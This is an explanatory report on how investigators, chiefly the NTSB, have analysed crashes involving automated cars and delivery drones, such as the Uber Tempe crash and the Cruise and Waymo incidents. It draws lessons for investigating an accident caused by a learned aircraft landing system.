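No official report on an aircraft or drone accident seems to have explained a decision made by a neural network. The closest aviation cases involve delivery drones, and their published findings mention no learned component. Road accidents provide better evidence because the NTSB has investigated several crashes of automated cars since 2016.

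### Amazon's delivery drones

Amazon's MK30 drone uses an onboard perception system to look for a clear landing spot, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Such systems often contain neural networks, but it is unclear whether this one does.

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that their lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, registered rain as the ground, and the drones shut off their propellers at over 200 feet. The NTSB found that a software update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain. If investigators suspected that an update had caused a similar fault in a neural network, they could replay the recorded sensor data through the versions from before and after the update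 and compare the results.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) covers another test accident, at Pendleton, Oregon, in February 2025. Amazon was testing how its MK30 drone copes with a blocked delivery area. Staff had deliberately put a cart there, and an employee flew a second drone above the MK30, which suffered substantial damage in a collision. The analysis starts from the operator's account of the test.

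On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that workers had put up the crane that morning, and that the second drone hit it while the operator was still dealing with the first impact. AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon said its internal review had found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology. Two collisions with one crane suggest that the cause was not a random fault in a single drone. But an investigator would still want to know whether the perception system detected the boom on either flight, and would need more than Amazon's statement to find out.

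### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own experimental driving system to a Volvo SUV. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the system's log:

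| Seconds before impact | System's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
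| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The system detected the pedestrian in time to stop but never predicted that the pedestrian would cross, partly because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. For example, if the system placed a pedestrian 6.0 metres from the SUV's lane and, half a second later, 5.3 metres from it, it could calculate a speed of 1.4 metres a second towards the lane. If the label changed in between, the system would have only the second position and could not calculate a speed.

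The system also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and it made no assumption about where an "other" object would go. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back the brakes for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had designed this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The operator received no alert during that second. If the system then found that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

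A rough calculation from the log shows what that second cost. The SUV was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres a second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A car that brakes steadily at *a* from a speed *v* needs a distance of

*v*² / 2*a*

to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, which gives 27 metres, so the system could not have stopped in time. But police estimated that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared, which gives 21 metres. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit the pedestrian, but much more slowly than the 39 mph it was doing.

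The explanation comes from the system's outputs and from rules that engineers wrote around the classifier. Investigators did not establish why the label kept changing, and did not need to. As with the false sensor values on Qantas flight 72, software that people could read turned an unexplained error into a dangerous action, and Uber could correct that software. It now keeps an object's history when the label changes, allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brakes immediately in an emergency.

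### What the Tempe findings rested on

The log was only one of the sources the NTSB used:

| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and changed the label repeatedly | Driving system's log |
| The system held back the brakes by design | Uber's description of its software |
| The operator looked down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact | Video from a camera facing the operator |
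| The operator's phone was streaming a television show | Streaming companies' records |
| An attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian | Tests at the site at the same time of night |
| Uber rarely checked how its operators behaved | Company documents and interviews |

The report's factual chapters mention no attribution method. Investigators had no saliency map to interpret, and the table shows how much they found out without one.

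The records also contradicted the operator, who told investigators that the personal phone had been in a purse and that the company's tablet had needed attention just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction with it at that time. Investigators could partly check Uber's own data against Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which had recorded some of the same measurements of the car's motion, and the two sets agreed. Only Uber's system had recorded the changing labels it gave the pedestrian, so investigators had no comparable way to confirm them.

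The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". The contributing factors were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, its lack of measures against their overreliance on automation, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

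The NTSB did not include the system's mislabelling of the pedestrian in the probable cause, but covered it in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of its system's limitations. In the hypothetical landing accident, the pilots were supervising the autopilot and could have taken over, so the NTSB might similarly name their failure to do so as the probable cause and treat the network's 12-metre error as background. If the investigation stopped there, the developer would have little reason to find out what caused the error.

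The report includes two simulations, both run by companies with an interest in the result. Volvo tested its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In the simulation, the SUV avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

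Uber simulated the crash using its September 2018 software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. By then Uber had changed how the system classified objects, predicted their paths and braked. The simulation therefore suggests that the new version would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which change mattered most.

### Data that only the manufacturer could read

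Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a damaged crash barrier at highway speed, killing the driver. Autopilot is a partial automation system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.

The car's logs showed that it sped up from 62 to about 71 mph in the last three seconds, with no braking or evasive steering, and that no hands were on the steering wheel during the last six seconds. The NTSB needed Tesla's help to decode the data. In April 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to the investigation for publishing information from the logs before investigators had checked it.

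The NTSB found that Autopilot steered into the area between two diverging lanes because of limitations in its vision software. The probable cause also included the driver's lack of response, which the agency linked to a phone game and overreliance on Autopilot. The software finding is a more direct criticism of a learned system than anything in the Tempe probable cause, but it does not identify the feature in the image that misled the software. A similar finding about the landing network would establish that the network was wrong, but not that the worn centreline caused the error.

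Investigators still depended on the manufacturer six years later. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that without Ford's support, investigators could not have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Ford itself needed a special tool from a supplier to read the driver-monitoring module.

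In the San Antonio crash, the BlueCruise module recorded nothing, so investigators had no images from the forward camera and no record of whether the sensors had detected the car ahead. Ford suggested that the module had suddenly lost power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not determine the reason. The car had also sent data to Ford wirelessly, but the main stream, which covered BlueCruise and the car's motion, ended five and a half minutes before the crash. A more limited stream, mostly about the driver's gaze, continued until six seconds before the crash. It showed that the system had alerted the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, to look at the road. In Philadelphia, the module worked but kept only two seconds of data from before the impact, with very low-resolution images.

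The driver-monitoring module did record the San Antonio crash. The driver had looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, in three glances, yet the system had rated the driver as attentive. Each glance restarted the countdown to the next warning, so engineers could again trace the failure to a rule they could read.

Investigators of the Philadelphia crash put a driver in the same model of car, in the position shown by the one image the driver-monitoring system had stored, with a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When the driver looked at the phone, the system recorded a gaze towards the windscreen, because its camera faced the driver and could not see the phone in the line of sight. The investigators needed the system's outputs for this experiment, but did not need to know its internal calculations.

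### Nine years of recommendations on recording

After a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that the US Department of Transportation define the data automated cars must record for a crash to be understood. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, to use that definition as a benchmark for new cars, and called for a standard reporting format. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the Mountain View report of 2020 made the same requests.

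The NTSB judged that neither body took adequate action. In 2021 NHTSA started requiring manufacturers to report certain crashes, but it did not specify what the cars should record. In 2024 it increased the period that ordinary crash recorders must cover from 5 seconds to 20, but it did not add any data about automation. It planned to consider adding such data, then dropped the plan in 2025.

In March 2026, the NTSB gave all three recommendations the status "Closed—Unacceptable Action/Superseded". In April, it issued a new recommendation, H-26-3, asking NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to record whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults in it or in related safety systems (NTSB, 2026). The United States had no such requirement at the time.

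Even if NHTSA adopts H-26-3 in full, investigators will not be able to re-run a car's decision, because the list includes neither camera images nor the software's version. It covers roughly the second recording level described for the landing network, the alarms and status data. The NTSB's wording allows NHTSA to add other systems, but the NTSB did not ask for inputs to be recorded.

The European Union acted sooner, requiring new car models from July 2022, and all new passenger cars from July 2024, to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The NTSB points out that these recordings also capture most of what partial automation does.

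### The Cruise collision and a review the company paid for

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit the pedestrian before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and in January 2024 published Exponent's analysis with a law firm's review of how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Exponent found that the system had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to pull over after a side impact instead of staying where it was. The pedestrian's legs were in one camera's view throughout, and the system detected them briefly, but it did not identify them as part of a person or track them. Exponent concluded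 that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and not driven on without checking.

These conclusions are more credible because they are unfavourable to the company that paid for them. Exponent also had access to recordings and engineers that an outsider would not. But Cruise chose Exponent, and readers cannot repeat the analysis without the taxi's data and software. The NTSB did not publish an independent account to compare it with. *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, the NTSB's list of its cases involving highly automated vehicles, does not include the collision.

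General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, 14 months after the collision. A major aircraft investigation can easily last that long, and if the developer shut down its program in that time, investigators would need to know who held the network and its training data.

### The open Waymo investigations

In April 2026 the NTSB listed two ongoing investigations of driverless vehicles, both involving taxis operated by Waymo. One concerns a taxi in Austin, Texas, that passed a school bus while children were boarding on 12 January 2026. According to preliminary facts in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi had nobody inside and stopped for the bus. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and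 the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

Investigators could rerun the software with the answer "Yes" to see whether the taxi would have waited. They would also want to know why the system needed to ask and what the assistant could see. The question is useful evidence because it shows in plain words what the system could not determine on its own. A landing network that outputs only a position leaves no such record, although if it also output a confidence figure, a low value could show that it had difficulty estimating the position.

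Waymo had already told NHTSA in December 2025 that it would update the software of 3,067 vehicles because of similar incidents. Philip Koopman, a researcher in autonomous-vehicle safety, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem. Investigators therefore cannot treat a software update as proof that the developer has found the cause, and they need to see whether the error stops. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* says that another report of a Waymo taxi passing a school bus, in Austin on 25 March, drew the NTSB's attention.

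The other open case is a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a nine-year-old crossing between queuing cars near a school. A Waymo taxi travelling at 17 mph braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. Investigators have video from both the taxi and a school surveillance camera, so they can check part of the company's record against an independent source. The preliminary account does not include the time when the system first detected the child.

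The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause in either case. Koopman expected the final report on the school buses to take 12 to 24 months, so it would come out in 2027 or early 2028.

### What carries over to aviation

The road cases suggest that investigators can explain much of an accident from a timed record of a system's outputs and a description of the conventional software around it. In the landing accident, they also have the harder task of showing why the network gave the wrong position. The Tempe investigation offers no model for this step, because its investigators did not have to publish a finding on which feature of the pedestrian or the bicycle had caused the classifier's errors.

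Aircraft recorders are much better protected than those in cars, and they run continuously. A car's crash recorder saves only a few seconds of data when a sudden change in speed triggers it. The landing aircraft's error lasted for the whole approach and involved no sudden change until the wheels left the runway, so such a recorder could have missed most of it. Uber's logs survived because the collision did little damage to the SUV, and aviation investigators cannot count on that. But the 88 parameters required on large US airliners include nothing from inside a learned system, so an aircraft's recorder could survive intact and still lack the data that Uber's log contained.

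Car fleets are larger than airline fleets and give investigators more cases to compare. According to the NTSB, Tesla alone reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. By contrast, suppose an airline has 50 turboprops that each make eight approaches a day, and the landing network makes a large error on one approach in 100,000. At 400 approaches a day, there would be such an error about once every 250 days, and crews would correct most of them. Investigators might have only one accident to study, and would depend on the airline having kept data from the approaches that ended safely.

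Certification records give aviation investigators an advantage. When Uber tested in Tempe, it had no formal safety plan, and neither Arizona nor the federal government had approved its driving system. After the crash, investigators had to learn how the system worked largely from Uber. The approval file for a landing network would exist before the first passenger flight, so investigators could compare it with what the company says after an accident, when the company has a reason to defend itself.

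Connected cars can send data to the manufacturer before anyone recovers a recorder. This is how Tesla learned of most of the crashes it reported. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB, because it had not designed its data collection to detect crashes. An airline would know about an accident at once, but the manufacturer of its flight automation could miss smaller errors unless the system reports them. Ford owners can also opt out of sharing data. An airline could agree to share data for its whole fleet, though pilots' unions would want a say in how the company uses it.

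Finally, US law requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country but only significant events on the roads. The agency could leave the Cruise collision to others, but it would have to investigate the crash of an airliner with a learned landing system. It can still decline to investigate smaller aviation events. It did so with the Amazon drone incident in Texas, which caused only minor damage, according to Flying. An early error by a learned system might well seem too minor to investigate.
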